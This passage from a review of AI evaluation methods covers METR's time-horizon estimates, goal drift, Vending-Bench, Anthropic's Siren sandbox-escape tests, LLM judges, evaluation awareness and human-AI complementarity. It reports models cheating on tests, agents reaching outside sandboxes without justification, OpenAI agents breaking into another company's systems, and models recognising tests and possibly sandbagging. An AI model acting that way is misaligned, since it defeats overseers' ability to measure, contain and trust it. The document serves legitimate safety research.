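METR considers none of these a robust measure of the model's capabilities. The 270-hour figure, nearly seven weeks of full-time work, is far beyond the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results. Leaving out the runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work. The 11.3-hour figure depends on METR having correctly identified the cheating, and on the assumption that a run with cheating is the same evidence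 about ability as an honest failure. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a different prompt might have produced a different horizon.

The three ways of handling runs in which the model cheated also measure different things. Counting cheating as failure estimates how much work the model completes within the rules, but it underestimates the model's ability if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success includes the model's skill at finding faults in tests. Leaving the runs out biases the estimate upwards if the model tends to cheat when it is stuck, because the tasks it couldn't solve disappear from the data.

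METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so the conclusion depends partly on evidence from the model's developer. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication, although METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

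METR was somewhat reassured that the model's misconduct was so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. But METR warned that a future model with fewer visible faults could be more worrying, since it might have learned to avoid detection. Reading transcripts would not help if they no longer showed evidence of misconduct.

### Goals and coherence over long runs

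Some problems, unlike cheating, need a long run to develop. For example, an agent may gradually stop pursuing its original goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied this in a simulated stock-trading job. They gave each agent a goal in its instructions, then exposed it to pressure towards a competing goal. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. Drift increased as models became more likely to repeat patterns from earlier in the record. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in their running-total task.

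*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon et al., 2026) repeated the trading simulation with newer models, which mostly resisted the pressure. However, many of the same models drifted when they took over a record in which a weaker agent had already drifted. Similarly, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 did well in conversations it took part in from the start but rarely corrected old ones that had gone wrong. This matters because companies may switch models partway through a long job, or let one agent continue another's work. A test in which each agent writes its own history would miss this problem.

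*Vending-Bench*, which the start-up Andon Labs published in 2025, tests whether an agent can run a simple business for several simulated months. The agent starts with $500 and a vending machine. It has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee of $2. Each of these tasks is easy, but a run can use more than 20 million tokens, far more than the model can read at once, so the agent has to keep notes.

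Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average result, ending with about $2,200 in cash and stock, but the worst of its five runs ended with $476, less than it started with. Every model had some runs that went badly wrong, often after a small misunderstanding, such as assuming that a delivery had arrived when it hadn't. In one run, Claude decided to close the business, saw that the daily fee was still leaving its account and tried to report this to the FBI as a crime.

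These failures were not clearly connected to when the model's memory filled up, so a lack of space doesn't seem to explain them. Instead, the agents seem to have had trouble recovering from a false belief once they had begun to act on it. With only a few runs per model, the averages are rough, and newer models may do much better. The gap between good and bad runs is more useful than the averages to anyone who plans to leave an agent in charge, since they will get only one run.

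### Leaving the sandbox

Developers often confine agents to a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks they can reach. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, published by Anthropic on 24 November 2026, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) tested what Claude models do when the sandbox has a weakness. They give an agent a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and place something outside it that would help the agent finish. A second, secure sandbox surrounds the first, so an agent that gets out can't affect real systems.

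Some of the tasks cannot be completed without leaving, according to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, a French news report. The instructions may stress urgency or tell the agent to search everywhere, but they never permit it to leave. An outcome check would reward an agent that finished the task by leaving, so Siren scores the agent's conduct instead.

Anthropic's Siren honeypot test covered six models, 26 sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. According to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), Anthropic distinguishes between trying to reach outside the sandbox, using something found there, and using it without any reasonable justification. The four newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2) looked, reached or tried to reach outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They went on to use what they found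 without reasonable justification in only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

News reports can confuse these measures. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) presents the rates of unjustified use as the rates at which models "went rogue" or fell for the trap. A reader could conclude that the newest models almost always stayed inside, but they looked or reached outside in up to a third of scenarios.

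Anthropic then added six rules and a description of the sandbox to the models' instructions. One rule barred the agent from reading files on the host machine outside its workspace, and another required it to stop and report the problem if the task needed access it didn't have. With these instructions, the four newest models reached outside in at most about 2% of scenarios. Across all six models, the rate fell by 68% to 96%.

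This large change suggests that the newer models often crossed the boundary because nobody had stated it clearly, not because they were determined to finish no matter what. This explanation fits Mythos 5 less well, since it still crossed the boundary in nearly a quarter of scenarios even with the rules. The smallest reduction for any model was 68%, so Mythos 5 must have crossed it in roughly 70% of scenarios or more before it had the rules.

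Giving the models a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox also reduced how often they reached outside it, by 7 to 33 percentage points. Adding a second tool, which showed whether another model had already reported the weakness, brought the rate for the newest models to between 1.1% and 10%. Anthropic also tested *auto mode*, which checks an agent's commands before they run. With the rules, the reporting tools and auto mode together, unjustified use fell to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5.

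These rates come from scenarios that Anthropic designed to be tempting, without the safeguards in its products, so they don't show how often Claude leaves a sandbox in ordinary work. The four newest models also mentioned that they might be in a test in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. The newer models behaved better, but Anthropic doesn't know how much of their restraint came from suspicion and how much from training. Comparing scenarios in which a model did and didn't mention a test would help, but it wouldn't settle the question, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

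## How far simulated users and automated judges can be trusted

Most of the tests described so far use a language model to play the user, score the result, or both. Several groups have checked these substitutes by giving people the same job and comparing the results.

### Simulated users and real ones

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 user simulators play the customers in the 165 shop and airline tasks of τ-bench. The agent (GPT-5.2), the tasks and the scoring program stayed the same, so any systematic difference in results had to come from the user.

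The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer, and its highest success rate with any of them was 77.8%. The table compares people's messages with those of GPT-4o playing the customer, and the differences may explain the gap in success rates.

| Share of messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
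| are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated users tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers before the agent asked for them. They politely tried something else where people were more likely to complain. The counts behind these findings are approximate because they rely on word lists and text patterns. The human participants were playing a role, and customers with their own money at stake may be less patient.

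In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate with simulated customers can be higher or lower than its success rate with people. They chose 18 of the shop tasks, three for each number of runs, from zero to five, that a GPT-4o agent had passed out of five with a simulated customer. The average success rate with the simulator was therefore 50% by design. With participants in the United States, it was 45.2%. On tasks with a 60% success rate with the simulator, the agent succeeded 39.0% of the time with people, but on tasks it had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people.

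The result for the hardest tasks partly reflects how the researchers chose them. An agent that can solve a task one time in five has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so some tasks probably looked impossible only because the agent was unlucky. Luck is a weaker explanation for the fall from 60% to 39%. The agent averaged about 68% over all the shop tasks, so correcting for luck would tend to raise the 60% figure. However, each level contains only three tasks.

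The choice of simulator also affects scores. Across all 115 shop tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who changed the simulator between two versions of an agent could mistake this difference for an improvement in the agent.

A single simulator also hides differences between users. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second rate comes from only 22 people. Differences between the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were not statistically significant.

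### Simulators trained on real conversations

Assistants learn to be clear and helpful, which may be why they make unrealistic simulated users. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, therefore trained a model called UserLM-8b to write the user's side. They took 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o summarise what each user wanted. UserLM-8b then learned to predict each user message from the summary and the conversation so far, and to recognise when the user would end the conversation.

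UserLM-8b stayed in character as a simulated user much better than an ordinary assistant did. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o kept to the user's role in only 39% of trials and otherwise tried to answer its own question, while UserLM-8b kept to the role in 94%.

Naous and colleagues then had GPT-4o solve maths and coding tasks. It scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They consider the lower figure more realistic, but they did not give the same tasks to people. UserLM-8b passed on only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and it often added requirements that weren't in the task, such as a ban on certain built-in functions. Some of the 17-point drop may therefore come from the simulator's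 mistakes, since GPT-4o couldn't be expected to meet requirements it wasn't given.

Zhou and colleagues' results support this doubt. The researchers scored each simulator's similarity to people from 0 to 100 by averaging four measures of behaviour, one of task outcomes and one of satisfaction ratings. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. UserLM-8b scored 62.0 and sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. Agents succeeded less often with UserLM-8b than with people, which the researchers attribute to the simulator's weakness at complex role-play.

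A simulator that makes an agent fail more often is not necessarily more realistic. Better instructions may not make a simulator more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT-5-mini based on what they had learned about real customers, its similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on 50 tasks.

One recommendation is to use simulators for broad comparisons, then have people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the agents rank in the same order.

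### Histories written by another model

A fixed-history test needs no simulator, but it has a different problem. The probability that a system fails in a live conversation is

P(failure) = Σ P(H) × P(failure | H)

where H is a possible history and the sum runs over all of them. A fixed-history test measures P(failure | H) for the histories its designers chose. It doesn't measure P(H), the chance that the system would produce such a history itself.

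Suppose system A starts to encourage a user's false belief in 1% of conversations and, once it has started, continues 80% of the time. System B starts in 30% of conversations but continues only 40% of the time. A test that begins after the first encouraging reply would rank B higher, because B fails 40% of the time and A fails 80%. In live conversations, however, A would fail 0.8% of the time and B 12%.

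Borrowed histories can also make a system look better than it is. If a stronger model wrote the first nine replies, a weaker model starts from correct work it might never have produced.

Claude Opus 4.5's uneven results on sycophancy fit this account, but the two tests used different conversations, so the gap between their results doesn't measure the bias. A direct measurement would run two systems through nine turns of the same scenario, then ask each the same tenth question twice, once after its own history and once after the other system's. Li and colleagues ran a similar test, but they replaced earlier replies with a neutral word rather than with another model's replies.

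A test with a simulated user can depend on how another model behaved during the test's development. When Pulipaka and colleagues built their sycophancy test, an automated auditor revised each scenario until a conversation with GPT-5.6 Luna gave that model a real chance to fail. A system that behaves differently may not face the same pressure.

Fixed histories are the right choice when the system really will inherit another model's conversation.

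### How a judge scores a long trajectory

A judge can't always read everything an agent saw, so evaluators have to decide what to show it. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 judges on web tasks such as shopping and updating work schedules. Experts had reviewed 1,302 trajectories and recorded whether the agent succeeded, caused side effects or got stuck in a loop.

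The judges used three main methods. Some read the agent's reasoning and actions along with a screenshot or description of the last page. Another read a summary of how each page differed from the one before and rated the run from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as success. Lù and colleagues' simpler judge received the final page as a screenshot or structured text and answered the same three questions as the experts.

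Other evaluators divide the work into smaller decisions. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which covers runs of hundreds of steps, the judge identifies the subgoals that each step serves. It then decides whether those subgoals are achievable at that point and whether the step makes progress towards them. This shows in more detail where a run went wrong, but gives the judge many more chances to make a mistake.

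### Agreement with people

Lù and colleagues cite an earlier finding that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time about which of two single replies was better. Among the judges they tested on whole runs, the highest *precision* was GPT-4o's 69.8%, where precision is the share of runs passed by the judge that experts also considered successful. Its *recall*, the share of successful runs that it passed, was 83.1%.

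These figures sound much worse than 80% agreement because they measure something different. Averaged across the three main sets of tasks, the experts judged roughly 27% of runs successful. At that rate, a judge with GPT-4o's precision and recall would agree with the experts on about 86% of runs, close to the 89.3% agreement between two experts. However, a judge could agree with the experts 73% of the time by marking every run a failure without reading it.

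*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with what chance would produce:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A κ of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. On the estimates above, GPT-4o's κ would be about 0.66.

Later checks of automated judges vary widely in size and design. *iOSWorld* (2026) compared judges with people on 128 phone-agent runs. *ClawTrack* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8's scores for 50 single turns with those of three experts, and *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) checked 73 subgoals from 20 agent conversations. *iPrefBench* (2026) used 100 phone runs and a list of criteria for each task. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), graduate students labelled 931 phone runs, and pairs of them agreed on whether a run had succeeded 88.4% of the time.

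| Comparison | What they scored | κ |
|---|---|---|
| *iOSWorld*, judge and people | Phone runs, one step at a time | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| Lù and colleagues, judge and experts | Whole web runs | About 0.66 (estimated above) |
| *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, people with each other | Whole phone runs | About 0.77 (calculated from 88.4%) |
| *ClawTrack*, judge and experts | Single turns | 0.85 |
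| *ClawTrack*, experts with each other | Single turns | 0.87 |
| *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, judge and people | Subgoals | 0.84 to 0.92 |
| *iPrefBench*, judge and people | Whole phone runs, using listed criteria | 0.94 |

Whole trajectories are not always harder to score than single turns, and the precision of the question seems to matter more. *iPrefBench* breaks each task into specific criteria, and its judge agreed with people more closely than the graduate students agreed with each other about overall success. In *iOSWorld*, a judge that saw the whole run did better than one that scored each step separately, mainly because the step-by-step judge was too lenient. These judges are newer than those of 2025, so better models may explain part of the improvement.

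Some of the high figures deserve caution. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* counted ambiguous cases as agreement. In *iPrefBench*, only one person scored each run, so its results don't show how often people would disagree. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) has three experts score each run using the same information the judge receives. This makes the comparison fair, but neither the experts nor the judge can notice a fault that the information leaves out.

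Automated judges agree with people much less often on questions that call for expertise and taste. Business Standard reports that a model assessing proposals for AI safety research agreed with experienced researchers only 60% of the time.

### Biases in judges and scoring programs

Judges tend to accept the agent's account of what it did. In one of Lù and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opens a product from the first row but writes that it has found the right one, and the judge marks the task as successful. In another, the user asks the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only adds it to the basket, yet the judge refers to a completed purchase.

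Automated judges' mistakes can change which agent looks better. On one set of web tasks, experts gave the GPT-4o agent a success rate of 42.3% and the Qwen2.5-VL agent 33.3%. A GPT-4o judge gave them 50.0% and 52.6%. Judges were even less reliable about side effects. When a GPT-4o mini judge reported one, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time.

According to Business Standard, Anthropic has warned of three other weaknesses. Automated judges may give higher scores to longer replies, give higher scores to models from their own company, or rate a reply as safe because it contains a warning, even when it also contains harmful information.

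*BabelJudge* (2026) proposes a way to test for length bias without human labels. It takes a correct trajectory, adds unnecessary steps and asks the judge which version is better. Other altered versions contain a call to a tool that doesn't exist or a wrong value in a tool call. Because the researchers introduced each fault, they know the right answer.

It is harder to rule out that a judge favours related models, and many tests do not. Pulipaka and colleagues used GLM-5.3-Flash to judge eight models, including GLM 5.3. GLM 5.3 had the third-highest rate of sycophancy, so there is no sign of strong favouritism, but a second judge from another company would be a better check. *iOSWorld* used Gemini as a second judge on 32 runs by GPT-5.4 Mini. Gemini agreed with people slightly more than a judge from GPT-5.4 Mini's own family did, but 32 runs are too few to establish a bias.

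Language models also give generous ratings when they play customers. Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more humanlike than people who had used it did, by 55% of the rating scale. But GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

Scoring programs avoid these biases but introduce others. The programs that Lù and colleagues examined had a precision of 83.8%, higher than any judge's, but they missed 44% of successful runs. One rejected the answer "The closest national park to Portland […] is Acadia National Park" because it accepted only the park's name.

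The results of the automated check in τ-bench were almost unrelated to customers' opinions. Customers in Zhou and colleagues' study considered the agent successful in about 67% of the conversations that passed the check and 70.6% of those that failed it. The customers were not always right, since they could be pleased with a refund that the shop's policy forbids, but a pass rate from this test is still poor evidence of customer satisfaction.

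### Models that recognise a test

Even a perfect simulator and judge would measure only how a system behaves during the test. That behaviour may change if the model has *evaluation awareness*, meaning it recognises that it is being evaluated. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic's models have in some scenarios recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report adds that this may happen more consistently than researchers believe.

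Long scenarios give the model more chances to notice something artificial, such as a customer who never makes a typing error or a company whose records contain only the files needed for the task. If each step had a 2% chance of revealing the test, 64% of 50-step runs would reveal it (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64). The actual chance per step is unknown, but awareness is common in some tests. In Anthropic's Siren, the newest Claude models mentioned that they might be in a test in around half of scenarios.

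Finding no violations is weaker evidence of good behaviour when the model may have recognised the test. If a model commits no violations in 1,000 independent runs, the upper 95% confidence limit on its violation rate is about 0.3%. If it mentions a possible test in 600 of those runs, the other 400 alone would support a limit of only about 0.75%. Even that limit may be too low, because the model may not mention every suspicion and the 400 runs may come from scenarios with less temptation.

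Models don't always behave better when they know they are being tested. A model might take more risks if it concludes that nobody can be hurt, or concentrate on beating the test. During the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, the models became focused on solving a cybersecurity evaluation and tried to reach information about it. Models might also *sandbag*, which means deliberately doing worse than they can, so a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities doesn't prove that a model lacks them.

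Anthropic has tried to make its scenarios more convincing by basing some on real internal transcripts and adding realistic infrastructure. It accepts that its methods for measuring whether models suspect they are being tested are imperfect, so a fall in the measured rate could mean that the tests have become more convincing or that the models mention their suspicions less often.

### Why 1,000 turns are not 1,000 independent results

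According to Ryan, Anthropic also recommends that evaluators report statistical uncertainty. The usual calculation can make results from conversations look far more certain than they are. Turns in the same conversation share a user, a subject and a history, so one bad reply makes others more likely.

The *design effect* measures how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of turns in each conversation, and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two turns in the same conversation. Dividing the total number of turns by the design effect gives the number of independent replies that would be equally informative. For 100 conversations of ten turns, the results are:

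| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 526 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 270 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |

Suppose a judge marks 10% of the 1,000 replies as inappropriate and ρ is 0.3. Treating the replies as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.1% to 11.9%. Correctly accounting for the correlation between replies reduces the effective sample size to 270 and gives an interval of 6.4% to 13.6%, which is almost twice as wide. If the judge marked 8% of a new model's replies as inappropriate, that might look like an improvement under the first calculation but not under the second.

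Longer conversations do little to solve this. If ρ stays at 0.3, extending all 100 conversations to 100 turns would produce 10,000 replies, but they would estimate the average only as precisely as 326 independent ones. Holding 200 conversations of five turns each would match the precision of 455 independent replies, with no more replies than the original test. Evaluators who want a precise average should therefore add conversations, although they still need long ones to find failures that appear late.

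The formula assumes that every pair of turns is equally correlated. Neighbouring turns are probably more correlated than distant ones, so evaluators often estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole conversations instead.

Checks on the judges have the same problem. *ClawTrack* bases its agreement figure on 200 pairs of scores, but these come from only 50 turns, each scored on four qualities. If the correlation within a turn (ρ) were 0.3, the 200 pairs would provide about as much information as 105 independent pairs.

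## Experiments on people and AI working together

When real people take part in a test, the result depends on what they tell the AI and what they do with its replies. An evaluator can therefore score the person and the AI as a team, then compare the team with each working alone.

### Uplift, reliance and complementarity

A team shows *uplift* if it does better than the person would have done without the AI. *Complementarity* is harder to achieve, because the team also has to beat the AI. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it as

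L(team) < min(L(person), L(AI))

where L is the loss, a measure of error such as the share of wrong answers. *Reliance* describes something else, namely whose answer the person ends up giving.

Suppose a radiologist and an AI each read the same 100 X-rays. Alone, the radiologist gets 30 wrong and the AI gets 20 wrong. They make the same mistake on 10 X-rays and disagree on 30. Of those 30, the AI is right on 20 and the radiologist on 10. The radiologist then sees the AI's readings and may change her own.

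| How often she follows the AI | When it is right (of 20) | When it is wrong (of 10) | Team's errors | Uplift | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely | 8 | 2 | 24 | Yes | No |
| Always | 20 | 10 | 20 | Yes | No |
| Selectively | 18 | 3 | 15 | Yes | Yes |

She made 30 errors working alone, so all three patterns show uplift. Reliance is highest in the second row, where she adds nothing to the AI's work. The team makes fewer than 20 errors only in the third row.

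However well she chooses, she can't get below 10 errors, because neither reading is right for those X-rays. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) turns this limit into a stricter benchmark by comparing the team with the better of its two members on each case, instead of the one with the better average. It proves that a team which only selects one of two answers can't beat this benchmark. To beat it, the team has to produce a new answer, which is possible with quantities. If a surveyor values a house at £90,000, the AI says £120,000 and the true price is £100,000, their average of £105,000 is closer than either estimate. The benchmark is harsh as a pass mark, since nobody knows in advance who will be right about each case, but it shows how much a team could gain by choosing well.

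### Gains that cost too much

The usual definition makes complementarity a yes-or-no property. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán object that it treats a tiny improvement the same as a large one, and ignores the time and effort that the improvement took. They propose to measure the gain and subtract its cost:

Δ = min(L(person), L(AI)) − L(team)

net gain = Δ − λc

Here c is the cost of working together, and λ is the smallest improvement an institution will accept per unit of cost. In the third row of the example, Δ is 5 errors per 100 X-rays. If working with the AI takes two extra minutes per X-ray, c is 200 minutes per 100 X-rays. A hospital that wants at least one error prevented for every 30 minutes would set λ at 1/30, which makes the net gain 5 − 6.7 = −1.7, so the collaboration is not worthwhile. A hospital that accepts one for every 50 minutes would get a net gain of 1, so the collaboration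 is worthwhile. Because the conclusion can depend on λ, Ferrario and colleagues ask institutions to report and justify their choice.

Ferrario and colleagues also object to the definition because a team can achieve complementarity and still perform poorly, if the person and the AI each do even worse alone, and because a good average can hide a group of patients for whom the team does worse. Nobody can calculate the gain until the right answers are known, so the radiologist can't use it to decide what to do with the X-ray in front of her. They conclude that past complementarity is useful evidence of a team's reliability, alongside evidence such as validation and monitoring, but that regulators shouldn't make it a target.

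### Results across many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). They included only experiments that measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

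People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person would do better than about 74% of unassisted people. But the combination did worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations.

According to Ferrario and colleagues' summary, average complementarity was significantly negative for prediction tasks and positive for creation tasks, such as producing text or images. One plausible reason is that a person and an AI can each improve a different part of a draft, whereas a diagnosis often requires choosing between their answers.

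The experiments of 2024 mostly involved older, non-generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, with almost entirely different studies:

| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with people alone | 370 | 1,955 |
| Average difference from people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Comparisons with the better partner | 370 | 171 |
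| Average difference from the better partner | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The pattern has held, with no clear evidence that it has become worse. The 95% confidence interval for the newer figure runs from −0.52 to −0.18, which includes the older figure. Only 9% of the new comparisons can test complementarity, because most of the experiments never measured the AI by itself. Studies that report only uplift can't show whether the person was still contributing anything.

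Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, which fits the explanation about drafts. They treat this as a hypothesis to test in later experiments, because studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the update. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the update may contain errors they missed.

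The comparison is also slightly biased against teams. In a small experiment, luck partly determines whether the person or the AI scores higher, so picking the higher score afterwards tends to exaggerate that partner's ability. More importantly, an average over such varied experiments doesn't show what a well-designed team could achieve.

### How often people could correct the AI

A direct way to look for that potential is to have people and an AI answer the same questions separately, then count how often the people are right and the AI is wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) did this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using 1,886 questions from nine existing datasets. Some questions tested knowledge or understanding of long texts, and others asked whether someone in a conversation was being deceptive. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and its most common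 answer was used. Several people also answered each question, from a group of more than 420 recruited online, and their answers were combined by majority vote.

The researchers left out one dataset on which the AI was 98.3% accurate. They used 40% of the remaining questions to set the rules for combining answers and tested the rules on the other 952. The AI got 68.9% of these right and the people 49.9%. The simplest rule kept the AI's answer when its confidence was above a threshold and otherwise used the people's answer. The best rules also took people's confidence into account and got 69.3% right.

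That gain of 0.4 percentage points is about four questions, and the study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect so small. It is therefore weak evidence of any complementarity. More informative is the share of questions that people got right and the AI got wrong, which was 8.9%. If that share holds for the test questions, someone who always knew whose answer to use would score

68.9% + 8.9% = 77.8%

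No method that chooses between the two answers can do better than this. The tested rules achieved less than a twentieth of the possible gain.

They fell so far short because it was hard to identify the questions that the people got right and the AI got wrong. The same figures imply that the reverse, with the AI right and the people wrong, happened on about 28% of questions, roughly three times as often. A rule that used the people's answer on randomly chosen disagreements would therefore do much more harm than good. The AI's confidence was little help because it was similar for right and wrong answers, and on the questions about deception it distinguished them no better than chance. As a result, the rules used the AI's answer at least 93% of the time.

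Xu and colleagues also tried helping people before they answered. On questions where the AI had little confidence, they showed participants its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from people accepting correct suggestions rather than catching the AI's mistakes. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had got right. On those it had got wrong, the rise was only 5.3 points and not statistically significant.

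The participants were not experts, and GPT-5-mini was the only AI tested. In a larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) used stronger models and questions about AI safety, such as whether an agent's plan was dangerous. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, and tested rules for combining the answers on 3,163 of those questions.

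| | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| AI alone | 68.9% | 65.3% (Claude Sonnet) |
| People right, AI wrong | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Ceiling from perfect choice | 77.8% | 78.0% |
| Result of combining answers | 69.3% | 0.3 points below the better partner, on average |

In the newer study, people and AI were almost equally accurate but often failed on different questions. Pairing people with a model also gave a higher maximum possible accuracy than pairing Claude Sonnet with Google's Gemini, whose mistakes overlapped more. However, the rules did not achieve this potential gain. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, partners and confidence measure. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, average accuracy was slightly lower than the better partner's.

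The ceiling was 13 points above the AI's own score partly because of the choice of questions. The researchers wanted tasks on which both people and the AI made mistakes, so they excluded datasets on which their screening model scored 70% or more. The gap would probably be smaller on easier tasks.

Assistance made people's accuracy change by only a point or two overall, but it changed which questions they got right. One method showed three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet in random order. On questions that Sonnet had got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with it. On those it had got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 points. This lowers the ceiling, which can be recalculated as

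65.3% + 34.7% × 0.206 ≈ 72.4%

The unassisted ceiling was 78.0%, so nearly half of the possible gain was lost. A second method, in which Gemini split each question into parts and left the uncertain ones to the person, had a similar effect. It often left people little to do. On questions about different cultures, for example, the AI had already filled in 96% of the parts.

Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish that the assistance caused the changes. The assistants also couldn't search the web, while the comparison models could on two of the datasets. Still, both studies found that AI help was much more useful when the AI was right. Human oversight of AI is meant to catch its errors, so an assistant that makes people agree with those errors defeats the purpose. Shi and colleagues suggest showing people evidence without the AI's verdict, which led to more appropriate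 reliance in an earlier fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues.

### What a single answer leaves out

In most of these experiments, either the person and the AI each gave a finished answer and one was then chosen, or the person read a fixed set of suggestions. The person and the AI could not ask each other questions.

Such designs can understate what a team could do. Suppose a patient knows that her chest pain gets worse when she lies down but doesn't know what this suggests, while an AI has the relevant medical knowledge but no information about the pain. Alone, both may give the wrong answer, and then a rule that chooses between their answers can't help, but one question from the AI could lead to the right diagnosis. The 78% ceilings above apply only to choosing between answers, not to conversations that produce new ones.

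Testing an AI alone can also make it look more useful than it will be. In such tests, the AI usually receives the full question as the researchers wrote it, while an AI helping a person receives only what the person types. It may therefore do worse in a real conversation than it did alone, and even a correct reply doesn't help if the person ignores it.

### A trial of medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured these losses in a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people at home with symptoms and agreed on the best action for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might be relevant. Participants had to choose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions behind their choice.

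The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups provided 600 responses.

When the models received the whole scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants who used these models did worse than the models alone, naming a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and choosing the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group, who used their usual methods, did about as well as these participants at choosing an action and significantly better at naming conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of success.

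The transcripts show where the right answer disappeared:

| Stage | Contained at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Models' answers to the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Models' replies in conversation with participants | About 69% (average of the three models) |
| Participants' final answers | Below 34.5% |

The first drop, of about 26 points, occurred before the model had made a useful suggestion. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. In two conversations, the model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the participant gave more details.

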